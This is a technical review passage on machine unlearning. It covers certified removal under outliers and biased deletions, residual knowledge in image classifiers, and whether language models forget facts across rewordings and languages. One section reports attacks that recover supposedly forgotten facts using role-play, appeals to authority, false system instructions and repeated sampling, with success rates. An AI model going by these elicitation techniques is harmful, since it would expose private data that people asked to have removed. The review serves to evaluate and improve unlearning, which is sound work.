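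The remedy is to limit outliers' influence during the original training. At each step, the developer discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest gradient values for each weight across the examples and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of deletions the developer wants to allow for. In the example above, dropping the largest and smallest numbers leaves an average close to zero, so unlearning starts close to the right answer. In the formula, the squared distance is replaced by a term that depends only on the number of deleted records and how well the model can fit the retained data. On synthetic data and California house prices, the ordinary procedure could take ten times as many unlearning steps as the robust one.

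The guarantee assumes a smooth loss that curves upwards everywhere (*strong convexity*), so there is exactly one best fit. Linear regression can satisfy this, but deep networks do not. The guarantee also covers forget sets of at most a third of the data, and less for some losses, although the experiments went up to 45%. The developer has to choose $f$ before anyone asks for deletion, and trimming reduces the influence of unusual records whether or not their owners ever ask. As a result, the model may serve people with unusual data less well, which the theorem doesn't measure.

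Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, used gradient ascent to unlearn examples from a small translation model. Out-of-distribution examples took more steps to unlearn than typical ones, but translation quality barely changed. Quality fell quickly when the model unlearned typical examples. They found that unlearning an example also unlearned similar examples in the training data, and typical examples have many of these, which explains the difference.

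An example can be unusual in several senses. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) distinguishes how strongly a model memorized the forget set from how entangled that set is with the retain set in the network's internal features. The two did not vary together, and even the most memorized examples were highly entangled with retained ones. An image that looks like an outlier to a person may therefore not be one in those features.

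### Biased deletion requests

A forget set can also be unusual as a group even when none of its records is extreme. If a new privacy law prompts thousands of people in one country to request deletion, the remaining data under-represents that country. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) shows how this weakens certificates based on Newton's method. The method uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the original weights to estimate the retrained weights in one step.

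The developer must then prove that the estimate lies within some distance $\Delta$ of the retrained weights and add noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about $4.8\Delta$. A biased deletion moves the best fit further from the old weights, where the curvature measured at those weights approximates the loss less well. This increases the provable $\Delta$ and therefore the noise, so the model keeps its certificate but becomes less accurate.

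Guo and Cao replace the single jump with a series of shorter ones, each confined to a *trust region* in which the approximation is reliable. After biased deletions from CIFAR-10, their unlearned network scored 3.2 points below a retrained one, compared with 9.3 points for an earlier certified method. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.4 and 4.2 points. The proof still requires the loss to be smooth and to curve upwards in the region the jumps cover. The certificate's reliability also depends on how well the developer estimates some of the constants in the bound.

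Their membership results show again why the retrained model is the right comparison. They tested whether an attack on the CIFAR-10 models could tell deleted images from unseen ones. The attack scored 53.3% against the earlier method and 54.4% against their own, so a developer aiming for 50% would prefer the earlier method. But it scored about 56% against the retrained models, which had never seen the deleted images, probably because a biased forget set differs from the unseen images regardless of training. The new method's score was closer to that of the retrained models, but only by 1.1 points.

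## Small changes to a forgotten image

A deleted picture with slightly altered pixels is the closest to the deleted data of all the unusual inputs a tester could show an unlearned classifier. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who withdraws from a payment system that recognises faces or palms. The system may reject the person's original picture but still accept a copy with a little noise added, which an intruder could use to get in.

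### Residual knowledge

An earlier workshop paper, *Are We Really Unlearning?* (Hsu, 2025), introduced the term *residual knowledge* for what a model still recognises in the vicinity of a forgotten image. *The Unseen Threat* turns it into a ratio. Take a deleted image $x$ with correct label $y$, an unlearned model $m$, a retrained model $a$, and random copies $x'$ that differ from $x$ by at most $\tau$. Then

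$$r_\tau(x, y) = \frac{\Pr[m(x') = y]}{\Pr[a(x') = y]}$$

If the unlearned model labels 60 of 100 altered copies correctly and the retrained model labels 40, the ratio is 1.5. Hsu and colleagues interpret a ratio above 1 as a trace of the deleted image. A ratio below 1 indicates over-unlearning, which they consider more tolerable. Computing the ratio requires a retrained model, so it is a tool for auditors rather than an attack.

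Hsu and colleagues average the ratios of all the images in a forget set, so a single image can dominate the result. Suppose the two models tie on nine images, and on a tenth the unlearned model gets 20 copies right and the retrained model gets one. The average ratio is then 2.9. If the retrained model gets no copies of an image right, that image's ratio is undefined. This happens for every image when a developer deletes a whole class, because a retrained model never predicts the deleted label. They plot ratios for this case too, but don't explain how they avoid dividing by zero.

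The definition limits the total distance between the copy and the original, but in the main experiments $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.013 shifts a pixel by about three of 255 brightness steps, which few people would notice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total distance is about 0.72, roughly 55 times the 0.013 stated as the norm.

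### From the ratio to disagreement

Hsu and colleagues use the ratio as a practical stand-in for *disagreement*, the share of copies to which the two models give different labels. Writing $p$ for the share that the retrained model gets right, they derive

$$r\,p\,(1-p) \;\le\; \text{disagreement} \;\le\; 1 - r\,p^2$$

Disagreement can fall below the predicted minimum. In the example, $r = 1.5$ and $p = 0.4$, so the predicted range is 0.36 to 0.76. Suppose the retrained model gets 40 copies right, the unlearned model gets those 40 and 20 more right, and both models give the remaining 40 the same wrong label. They then differ on only 20 of the 100 copies, so disagreement is 0.20.

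The derivation multiplies the chance that the unlearned model is right (0.6) by the chance that the retrained model is wrong (also 0.6). This is valid only if the two models' errors are independent across copies. Training the models separately doesn't ensure this, because they label the same copies, and noise that obscures an aeroplane's wing will probably cause errors in both.

The paper's data suggest that errors do coincide. On one set of 100 unaltered forget images, a retrained model got 13 wrong and a model unlearned with RURK, the paper's method, got 14 wrong. If their errors had been independent, one model would have been right and the other wrong on about 23 images, but they disagreed on only six. This compares different images, not copies of one image, but I see no reason why copies would behave differently.

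Without the independence assumption, the ratio guarantees only that disagreement is at least $|r-1|\,p$, which is 0.20 in the example. At a ratio of 1, the models could disagree on anywhere from none to all of the copies, since each might get a different 50 right. Hsu and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that a ratio of 1 can occur only when the two models are the same, and that disagreement vanishes as the ratio approaches 1. Even their own lower bound on disagreement is 0.24 when $r = 1$ and $p = 0.4$.

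### Prevalence

Each experiment deleted half of one class. The forget set was 2,000 aeroplanes from CIFAR-10, 650 photographs from ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes of 1,300 images, or 100 aeroplanes from small CIFAR-5, which has five classes of 200 training images. Hsu and colleagues compared RURK with eleven existing methods, though not all of them on every dataset. These included gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, selective synaptic dampening, plain and noisy fine-tuning on the retain set, two methods that change only the last layers, and three that make a one-off correction to the weights.

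On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning left a ratio nearly as high as the original model's. This adds little, because the fine-tuned model also labelled every unaltered forget image correctly, while a retrained model got 9.5% wrong. The ratio is more useful for methods whose error on the unaltered images is similar to a retrained model's. One of these is NTK, which treats the network's output as linear in its weights and solves for the weights that retraining would give. On small CIFAR-5, its error on the forget set was 7.0%, close to the retrained model's 8.3%, but its ratio on noisy copies stayed above 1.

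The table shows the percentage of forget images with a ratio above 1 for NTK and for noisy gradient descent (NGD), which fine-tunes on the retain set and adds random noise to each update.

| Noise $\tau$ | NTK, small CIFAR-5 | NGD, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.003 | 3% | 1.9% |
| 0.006 | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.013 | 11% | 8.5% |
| 0.019 | 26% | 9.3% |
| 0.025 | 39% | 8.1% |
| 0.031 | 48% | 7.0% |

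At a noise level of 0.013, the affected images are 11 of the 100 in small CIFAR-5 and about 170 of the 2,000 in CIFAR-10. Hsu and colleagues say residual knowledge is prevalent across existing methods, but they report these counts for only two of these methods.

The zeros in the first row look wrong. In the run for which the paper gives detailed errors, NTK labelled 93% of the unaltered images correctly and the retrained model 87%, so only NTK was right on at least 6% of them. These should be the clearest cases of residual knowledge, but the count seems to leave them out because they have a zero in the denominator. If so, some of the rise with noise could come from noisy copies that the retrained model happens to label correctly, which would bring those images back into the count.

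A more serious problem with the small CIFAR-5 figures is that the "retrained" model had presumably already seen the forget images. Hsu and colleagues say they trained all models from scratch, but according to their appendix, they first trained the small CIFAR-5 models on all of CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned the retrained model for 100 epochs, compared with 25 for the original model. Earlier exposure would tend to hide residual knowledge, and longer fine-tuning could hide or exaggerate it, so the 11% is hard to interpret.

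On CIFAR-10, noise mostly revealed the opposite of residual knowledge. The NGD model misclassified 13.6% of the unaltered forget images, against 10.2% for the retrained model. At the highest noise level, the error rates were 91% and 27%. The difference was much clearer on the noisy copies, but it showed the unlearned model recognising less than it should have. The model may handle noise badly in general. Its accuracy on noisy copies of ordinary test images would settle this, but the paper doesn't report it.

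### How much two retrained models differ

These counts mean little without the count that perfect unlearning would produce. A developer could find it by retraining twice and putting the second retrained model in the numerator. The ratio for any given image would then be as likely to be above 1 as below it, even though neither model had trained on the image.

Exact unlearning should tend to produce an average ratio slightly above 1. If one retrained model gets 60 copies right and the other gets 40, the ratio is either 1.5 or 0.67, depending on which count is the numerator, and the average of the two is 1.08.

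Hsu and colleagues have no such control. They leave the retrained model off their plots because its ratio is 1 at every noise level, but the ratio is 1 only because they divide the model's score by itself.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, give an idea of what the control would find. They trained pairs of networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. On CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18s disagreed on nearly as many test images as either got wrong, with test error typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

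The retrained model never trained on the deleted aeroplane images, and it got 10.2% of them wrong. If the relation between error and disagreement holds within one class, a second retrained model would probably disagree with it on about 8% to 10% of them. The original model, which had trained on all of them, disagreed with it on 10.2%. This measure therefore barely distinguishes a model that trained on the deleted images from one that didn't.

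Chance also largely determines which images a given model gets wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and scored 60,000 networks on each half, repeating this for several training lengths. After long training, a network that did unusually well on one half was hardly more likely to do well on the other. A single retrained model is therefore a poor guide to whether an unlearned model should get any one image right.

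Hsu and colleagues average their main results over three trials, which may be too few. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 original models for each image task and ran each unlearning method ten times on every one. For most methods, the choice of original model affected the results more than the randomness in unlearning. With selective synaptic dampening, accuracy on a deleted class varied between original models with a standard deviation of about 21 points. *SUPREME* (2026) found even larger variation over ten seeds when the forget set was a random sample.

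Better controls exist, but they require training more models. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) compares the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, using the per-example measure that Georgiev and colleagues proposed. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), which tests language models on invented facts, retrains its reference model several times to measure how much the references differ. No one can say how much of the ratio is residual knowledge until it is also measured against multiple retrained models.

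### Is disagreement inevitable?

Hsu and colleagues also argue that no certificate of unlearning can rule this problem out. In their first proposition, they claim that, with probability $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, adversarial examples made by attacking the unlearned and retrained models differ in probability by a factor of at least $e^{2\varepsilon}$, where the certificate allows $e^{\varepsilon}$. As worded, the proposition can't be right, because it covers every set of possible images, including the set of all images, which has probability 1 for both models.

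The second proposition is the basis for calling disagreement "inevitable". It has three premises:

1. The unlearning method satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition of certified unlearning.
2. The inputs lie on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of pixel values.
3. The two models agree on at most half of that surface.

The conclusion is that the models disagree on an image, or on some copy of it within distance $\tau$, with probability at least

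$$\frac{2\delta}{1-e^{-\varepsilon}}\left\{1 - O\!\left[\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon - \tfrac{d-1}{2}\tau^2\right)\right]\right\}$$

The geometry behind the curly bracket is sound. In many dimensions, if a region covers half of a sphere's surface, nearly all of the surface lies close to the region's edge. So if the models disagree on half the surface, a short step from almost any point reaches one where they disagree. With 3,072 dimensions, a step of 0.03 leaves at most 16% of the surface out of reach. For a photograph with 150,000 pixel values, the same step leaves practically none of it out of reach.

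But the factor in front of the bracket is only about 0.00003 when $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, so the proposition guarantees disagreement with a probability of roughly one in 32,000. Extra dimensions can't raise this guarantee, because the bracket never exceeds 1. It is strange to call disagreement inevitable when the guaranteed probability is this low.

The proof also fails to establish even this small probability. It relies on a lemma showing that models which one procedure is more than $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times as likely to produce as the other occur with probability *at most* $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$. The propositions then treat this upper bound as a lower bound. Exact unlearning is a counterexample, because it satisfies the definition for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, yet never produces such models. Tightening $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 at the same $\delta$ should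 also bring the models closer together, but under the formula it raises the supposedly guaranteed disagreement about sevenfold.

A later step assumes that any two models with different weights disagree on the image, though real networks with different weights usually agree.

The third premise is the hardest to accept. Hsu and colleagues say it is easy to satisfy with more than two classes. But under the relation Jiang and colleagues found, two networks would disagree on half of all images only if each got about half of them wrong, and the retrained CIFAR-10 model got under 7% of test images wrong.

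Most points on the sphere look like static, and two good classifiers may well disagree about static. But a conclusion drawn from that disagreement would also be about static. Photographs occupy a vanishingly small part of the sphere, and all of them could lie in the region that the argument doesn't cover.

A simpler reason to expect disagreement is that two separately trained models differ on some images even under exact unlearning. The paper says perfectly indistinguishable models are identical and cannot disagree, but this confuses identical *distributions* of models with identical models.

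A certificate covers altered copies of a forgotten image to the same extent as any other input. Ignoring $\delta$, if 30% of retrained models label a particular noisy copy correctly, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ at most 82% of unlearned models can do so. This limit is loose, but adding noise to the image doesn't make it looser. Hsu and colleagues themselves note that the guarantee still holds after any further processing of the model.

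### RURK

Their remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the original model to keep its accuracy on the retain set while raising its error on the forget images and on altered copies of them. As implemented, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \lambda_f\, L_{\text{forget}} - \lambda_a\, L_{\text{copies}}$$

where each $L$ is an average loss against the correct labels, and the two $\lambda$s set how hard RURK pushes. In principle, RURK searches for altered copies that the model still recognises. To save computation, the main experiments instead drew one random noisy copy of each image, which makes RURK about as cheap as ordinary fine-tuning.

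On CIFAR-10, RURK had the smallest average gap from retraining, at 2.65 points, but NegGrad+ was at 2.71, a negligible difference over three trials. SCRUB's gap was 4.84. The gap is the average of the differences in accuracy on retained, forgotten and test images and in the success of a simple membership attack. When the developer deleted a whole class, retraining only the last layers came closer to full retraining than RURK did, with a gap of 0.84 against 1.70.

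RURK also had the smallest gap of the four methods compared on ImageNet-100, but the retrained model there was a weak reference. It classified 68.4% of test images correctly, against 72.7% for the original model, although its training set lacked only 650 of the original's some 130,000 images. A retrained model that is less accurate overall recognises fewer noisy copies of any image, which raises the ratio for every method.

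NegGrad+ uses the same loss without the last term, so Hsu and colleagues attribute RURK's lower residual knowledge to that term. This is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where RURK gave the unaltered forget images a weight $\lambda_f$ of 0.03 and their noisy copies a weight $\lambda_a$ of 0.00045, so the copies contributed very little. NegGrad+ gave the forget images a weight of only 0.001 and ran for one epoch instead of two. RURK's much stronger training against the unaltered images could explain the difference.

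The results on Small CIFAR-5 show more clearly that the noisy copies matter. With $\tau = 0$, which makes the copies identical to the originals, RURK left the error on the forget set at zero. With $\tau = 0.03$, the error was 5.7%, compared with 8.3% for retraining. A developer can easily add too much noise, however. With $\tau = 0.10$, the error was 29.7%, and test accuracy fell from 93.8% to 87.8%.

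The next table shows results for noisy copies of the CIFAR-10 forget images. Each cell gives the model's error, followed by its disagreement with the retrained model.

| Model | No noise | Noise 0.0125 | Noise 0.0314 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10% / – | 15% / – | 27% / – |
| Original | 0% / 10% | 1% / 15% | 17% / 26% |
| NGD | 14% / 18% | 50% / 49% | 91% / 80% |
| RURK | 11% / 15% | 23% / 24% | 62% / 53% |

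On the unaltered images, RURK's error rate closely matches the retrained model's. On copies with the most noise, its error rate is 35 percentage points higher than the retrained model's, while the original model's is 10 points lower. RURK also disagrees with the retrained model more than the original model does at every noise level. So on this dataset, RURK makes the model behave less like a retrained model near the deleted images.

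An attacker might be able to exploit this kind of over-unlearning by adding noise to a candidate picture and checking whether unusually little noise stops the model recognising it. Hsu and colleagues suggest a related attack for future work, based on the smallest change that makes a model recognise a forgotten image again.

The cause is the missing-targets problem. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that without a retrained model they can limit how high the ratio goes, but not how low. Like some other methods, RURK combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* attributes the failures of such methods largely to statistical dependence between the two sets.

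The damage may also reach real pictures that resemble the deleted ones. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, prove for linear regression that gradient ascent on one example $x_f$ raises the squared error on a retained example $x_q$, compared with retraining, roughly in proportion to

$$\langle x_q, x_f \rangle^2$$

For feature vectors of equal length, unlearning harms an example with a similarity of 0.9 to the deleted one 81 times as much as an example with a similarity of 0.1. Deleting half of the couches from CIFAR-100 produced the same pattern. Gradient ascent lowered overall test accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with retraining, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 31.0% on test couches and from 99.7% to 66.6% on retained couches.

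RURK's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images was 0.7 points below the retrained model's. If all of that loss came from the aeroplane class, accuracy on aeroplanes would be seven points lower, and the paper's averages would not show it.

Dolgova and Stich instead train a small network on the retained images most similar to the forget set and use its predictions as the model's targets for the deleted images. Accuracy on the deleted couches was 53.4%, compared with 47.4% for retraining and 67% to 79% for the other methods. They did not test noisy copies, but having a target should make overshooting on them less likely.

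In principle, RURK could also have a certificate. If the developer added noise to every update, and the original training had met a similar privacy standard, existing theory would bound how far the resulting model differs from a retrained one. The bound depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the weights. Including more heavily altered copies makes the loss less smooth, which increases $\varepsilon$ and weakens the certificate. Hsu and colleagues argue from theory that this trade-off exists, but they did not measure it. The version of RURK they tested has no certificate because it adds no noise to its updates.

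## Reworded and translated questions to language models

Researchers test language models by changing the wording or language of a question while keeping its meaning. Text has no close counterpart to altering a few pixels in an image, because changing one word can change a question's meaning. Someone who wants the address of the woman in the blog post can ask for it in many ways, and the developer will have used only a few of them when unlearning it.

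### Why forgetting may stop at one wording

Most unlearning methods for language models train on pairs of a question $x$ and an answer $y$. NPO's loss, for example, depends only on the probability of $y$ given that exact $x$. Training can lower this probability by weakening whatever in the weights links the person in the question to the fact, which would affect every wording of the question. It can also do so by changing how the model responds to the particular words of $x$, which leaves the answers to other wordings unchanged. Training on the retain set at the same time probably favours the narrower change, because that change disturbs fewer other answers.

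Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that models trained to refuse questions about the material to be forgotten tended to link particular phrases in those questions with "I don't know". The models often failed to refuse when the same question was reworded.

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in Hindi, which people write both in its native Devanagari script and in Roman letters. Using questions in Roman letters, the researchers made a model forget which genre an invented author writes in. The model's probability of giving the correct answer, averaged per token, fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001 for the question in Roman letters, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 for the same question in Devanagari. The answer was in Devanagari both times, so only the script of the question differed.

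That is a single question, but the pattern held across 318 facts, two model families and two unlearning methods. Asking in the script used for unlearning, rather than the other script, lowered the answer's probability by a further factor of about 400 for SimNPO (a simplified version of NPO) and nearly 4,000 for RMU. All these runs stopped after 100 updates, so they don't show whether longer training would have closed the gap.

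Rewording a question within English also affects the probability an unlearned model gives to the correct answer. Skow and colleagues compared nine kinds of rewording in models unlearned with SimNPO, counting how often each kind gave the correct answer a higher probability than another kind did. Changes to modal verbs (words like "can" and "could") did so most often, in 67.6% of comparisons, followed by changes to subordinate clauses (58.8%) and switches between questions and commands (58.1%). Changes of word order did so least often, in 41.7% of comparisons.

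This ranking shows which wordings work best, but not which ones unlearning missed. The win rate for modal-verb changes fell from 77.7% before unlearning, and the rate for synonyms also fell. Rewordings that reorganise information across clauses or sentences gained the most, rising from 37.3% to 44.2%. Forgetting therefore seems to carry over to new words better than to new sentence structures, although some of these comparisons use only a few dozen questions.

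### Residual access in 174 languages

Skow and colleagues' benchmark covers 174 combinations of language and script, which I will call languages for short. They fine-tuned three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, on TOFU's invented authors in one language at a time, using 27 languages in turn. They then unlearned some of the authors in that same language and tested the model in the others. For each original model, they also trained one without the forgotten authors. This allowed them to define *residual access*:

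$$R = \frac{p_{\text{unlearned}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{retrained}}}$$

Each $p$ is a model's average probability for the correct answers. If the original model scores 0.85, the retrained model 0.25 and the unlearned model 0.40, then $R = 0.15/0.60 = 0.25$, so a quarter of what the model gained from the forget set is still accessible. The share removed is $1 - R$. Subtracting the retrained model's score matters because even that model can predict much of a correct answer by repeating the question.

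To compare methods at the same amount of forgetting, Skow and colleagues stop every run at the first checkpoint where removal averages at least 95% across the languages used for unlearning and is at least 90% in each. Otherwise, a method that runs for longer might look thorough in other languages only because it has damaged the whole model, and one that stops early might seem harmless because the model has forgotten little.

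The table shows how much each method removed. Gradient difference is the method that works much like NegGrad+.

| Method | Same language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 30.0% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 71.1% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 18.0% |

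RMU matched retraining almost exactly in the language used for unlearning. When both question and answer were in another language, it removed only 63.5% of access to the targeted knowledge on average. Russian was most often the language with the most access left, in 27 of 70 models.

Gradient difference's average of 110.5% means that it pushed the correct answers below the retrained model's level, so its apparent lead in the last column reflects over-unlearning. Stopping at equal forgetting in one language doesn't prevent over-unlearning in another.

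These percentages also apply to very different starting amounts. Fine-tuning raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average in the language of training, but by only 0.09 when question and answer were both in another language, so the third of the increase that remains after RMU is usually small.

Other studies also found that forgetting crosses languages unevenly. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that it spreads best between languages that share a script and a family. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) found that, after unlearning with NPO, some facts that could not be retrieved in one language could still be retrieved in languages left out of unlearning. This was true for all eight starting languages. The choice of layers may also matter. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure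 in Large Language Models*, report that unlearning in just a few languages erased facts across languages when it changed only the middle layers, where a model represents different languages similarly.

### Facts learned in several languages

Skow and colleagues also trained nine models on the same facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in one language. Averaged over the nine models and every choice of language, 82% of the access to the facts remained in the other five languages. By contrast, when a model had learned the facts in only one language, SimNPO removed 82% of the access in other languages.

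A model that learned a fact only in English probably relies on the English version to answer in German, so damaging that version also affects its German answers. The model doesn't rely on the English version like this if it learned the fact separately in German.

The models also leaked facts in their written answers. After English-only unlearning, 55% of the answers across the six languages revealed the whole fact, according to a language model judge. English is one of the six, so if the models leaked nothing in English, the rate in the other five would average 66%. Unlearning in all six languages reduced full leaks to 14% but raised the share of gibberish from 3% to 17%.

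*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, translated 40 TOFU questions about two forgotten authors into seven languages and put them to four unlearned versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks.

The most likely explanation is that the model could never answer most of these questions. It had learned the facts from TOFU's English text. Before any unlearning, Skow and colleagues tested the same Llama model after training in one language and found that it had gained meaningful access to the facts in only 29.6% of the other languages. Gupta and colleagues don't report their original model's score on the translated questions, so there is no baseline for the 2.95%.

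The breakdown by language supports this explanation. All four methods had the same leak rates of 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Methods as different as NPO and RMU are unlikely to have matching rates by coincidence, so the rates probably reflect which questions the model could answer, or guess, in each language.

The two studies also measure different things. Gupta and colleagues counted a leak when a written answer shared enough words with a reference answer. This method can miss a correct answer that uses different words, and would miss one in a different language from the reference. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) found that English-only unlearning can make a model reply in a different language from the question, which makes word matching even less reliable.

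The probabilities in Skow and colleagues' main results can instead overstate how likely a model is to write the answer. The tester gives the model the correct answer so far and scores only the next token, so a model can score well on a sentence it would never have started. An average of 0.8 per token over a 20-token answer gives only about a 1% chance of writing that answer word for word. The 55% figure is a fairer comparison with the 2.95% because both concern written answers. It comes from models that had learned the facts in all the languages tested.

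The risk from translation depends on how many languages a fact appears in. A private person's address may be online in only one language, but news about a politician is usually available in dozens, so unlearning it in English alone would probably leave most of it accessible.

### Persistent questions in English

Gupta and colleagues' main result is about English questions. Microsoft Research publicised it in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?* The team first scored six unlearning methods on TOFU's standard test. Two of these only add material to the prompt and did badly as the forget set grew, so the team attacked only the other four: NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers.

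With two authors to forget, forget quality was 0.919 for NPO and AltPO, 0.999 for SimNPO and 0.765 for RMU. Forget quality is the p-value of TOFU's statistical test against a retrained model, so a high value means that the test found no clear difference, which is weak evidence with only 40 questions.

For the attack, a second language model wrote questions to elicit the forgotten answers and revised those that failed. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a success. The table gives the success rate for each type of question.

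| Type of question | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Text completion | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Hypothetical | 80.0% | 77.5% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Structured reasoning | 60.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% | 82.5% |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
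| False system instructions | 87.5% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Average | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The rate with no unlearning was 87.5%, so the four methods achieved very little on this measure. Direct questions succeeded 80% of the time on average, only about seven points less than appeals to authority and false system instructions. This is weak support for Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that strategic prompting recovers what ordinary questions don't. Either the models would reveal the answers to almost anyone who kept asking, or the scoring counts many replies that reveal nothing as successes.

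### What a model that never saw the facts would score

Attacking a retrained model would show whether the correct answers were leaked or guessed, but Gupta and colleagues didn't do this. Some of the answers are easy to guess. In their main example of a leak, the model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author with the surname Al-Kuwaiti. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, point out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, so random guessing gets half of those right.

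A question can also supply part of its own answer. According to work published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, some unlearning tests give the model substantial new information. One of Gupta and colleagues' questions states a fact about an author and asks how it influenced the author's books, and a sensible guess counted as a partial leak.

The judge model also made mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores. The judge had called seven of them leaks, but two of those seven gave wrong answers. One wrong reply, which gave false occupations for both of an author's parents, scored 0.739, higher than three replies that reproduced the correct answer word for word. Ten hand-picked replies are too few to estimate an error rate. Gupta and colleagues note that the judge's scores correlate strongly with word overlap (0.92), but this does little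 to show that the judge is accurate, because a false answer in the expected sentence form shares most of its words with the true one.

The residual access depends heavily on how a retrained model would score, and the paper lacks that control. Assuming that the 87.5% comes from the original model, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear, NPO's 72.8% would mean that 83% of the access remained if a retrained model scored zero. The residual would be 47% if the retrained model scored 60%, and 16% if it scored 70%.

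### One answer or many samples

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) includes a retrained model in a related test. Most unlearning benchmarks use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. If a forgotten name is the second most probable continuation, greedy decoding never outputs it, but a user who asks repeatedly will eventually see it. Often only the first token of a secret is improbable, and once the model picks it, the rest follows with high probability.

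If $S_1, \dots, S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ independent answers to the same question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right]$$

If each answer leaks independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one leak in $k$ answers is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 1% chance per answer becomes a 72% chance over 128 answers.

Reisizadeh and colleagues made Llama-3.2-1B forget 20 TOFU authors and sampled 200 answers to each question. A separate model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are two newer unlearning methods. The paper's own method, RULE, repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds the leaking ones to the forget set.

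| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The retrained model was never trained on the authors, yet it gave the right answer at least once in 128 tries for about 62% of the questions. Most of NPO's 74.5% is therefore not evidence of leftover memory. The same thing happened with a question about news articles, which asked what number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model's 64 answers included the right number, 669.

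Residual access calculated from these figures is 31% for NPO with one answer and 47% with 128. A single answer therefore understates what NPO left behind, but by much less than the raw rates suggest. For gradient difference, residual access barely changes, from 77% to 81%.

The number of sampled answers can also change which method looks better. LoUK leaked less than half as often as BLUR-NPO when one answer was sampled, but more often when 128 were. Both leaked less often than the retrained model, and RULE leaked far less often than that model. This suits a developer who wants a fact never to appear, but it is over-unlearning if the goal is to match retraining.

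Leakage depended heavily on *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen share of the total probability. With top-p at 0.2, repeated sampling revealed little more than a single answer, even at a high temperature (the setting that makes sampling more random). An operator can reduce this leakage by lowering top-p, but anyone with the weights can raise it again.

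### The worst of many rewordings

Singh and colleagues apply the same worst-case rule to wording. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every version of the question, including versions preceded by three unrelated questions and their correct answers, which encourage the model to respond.

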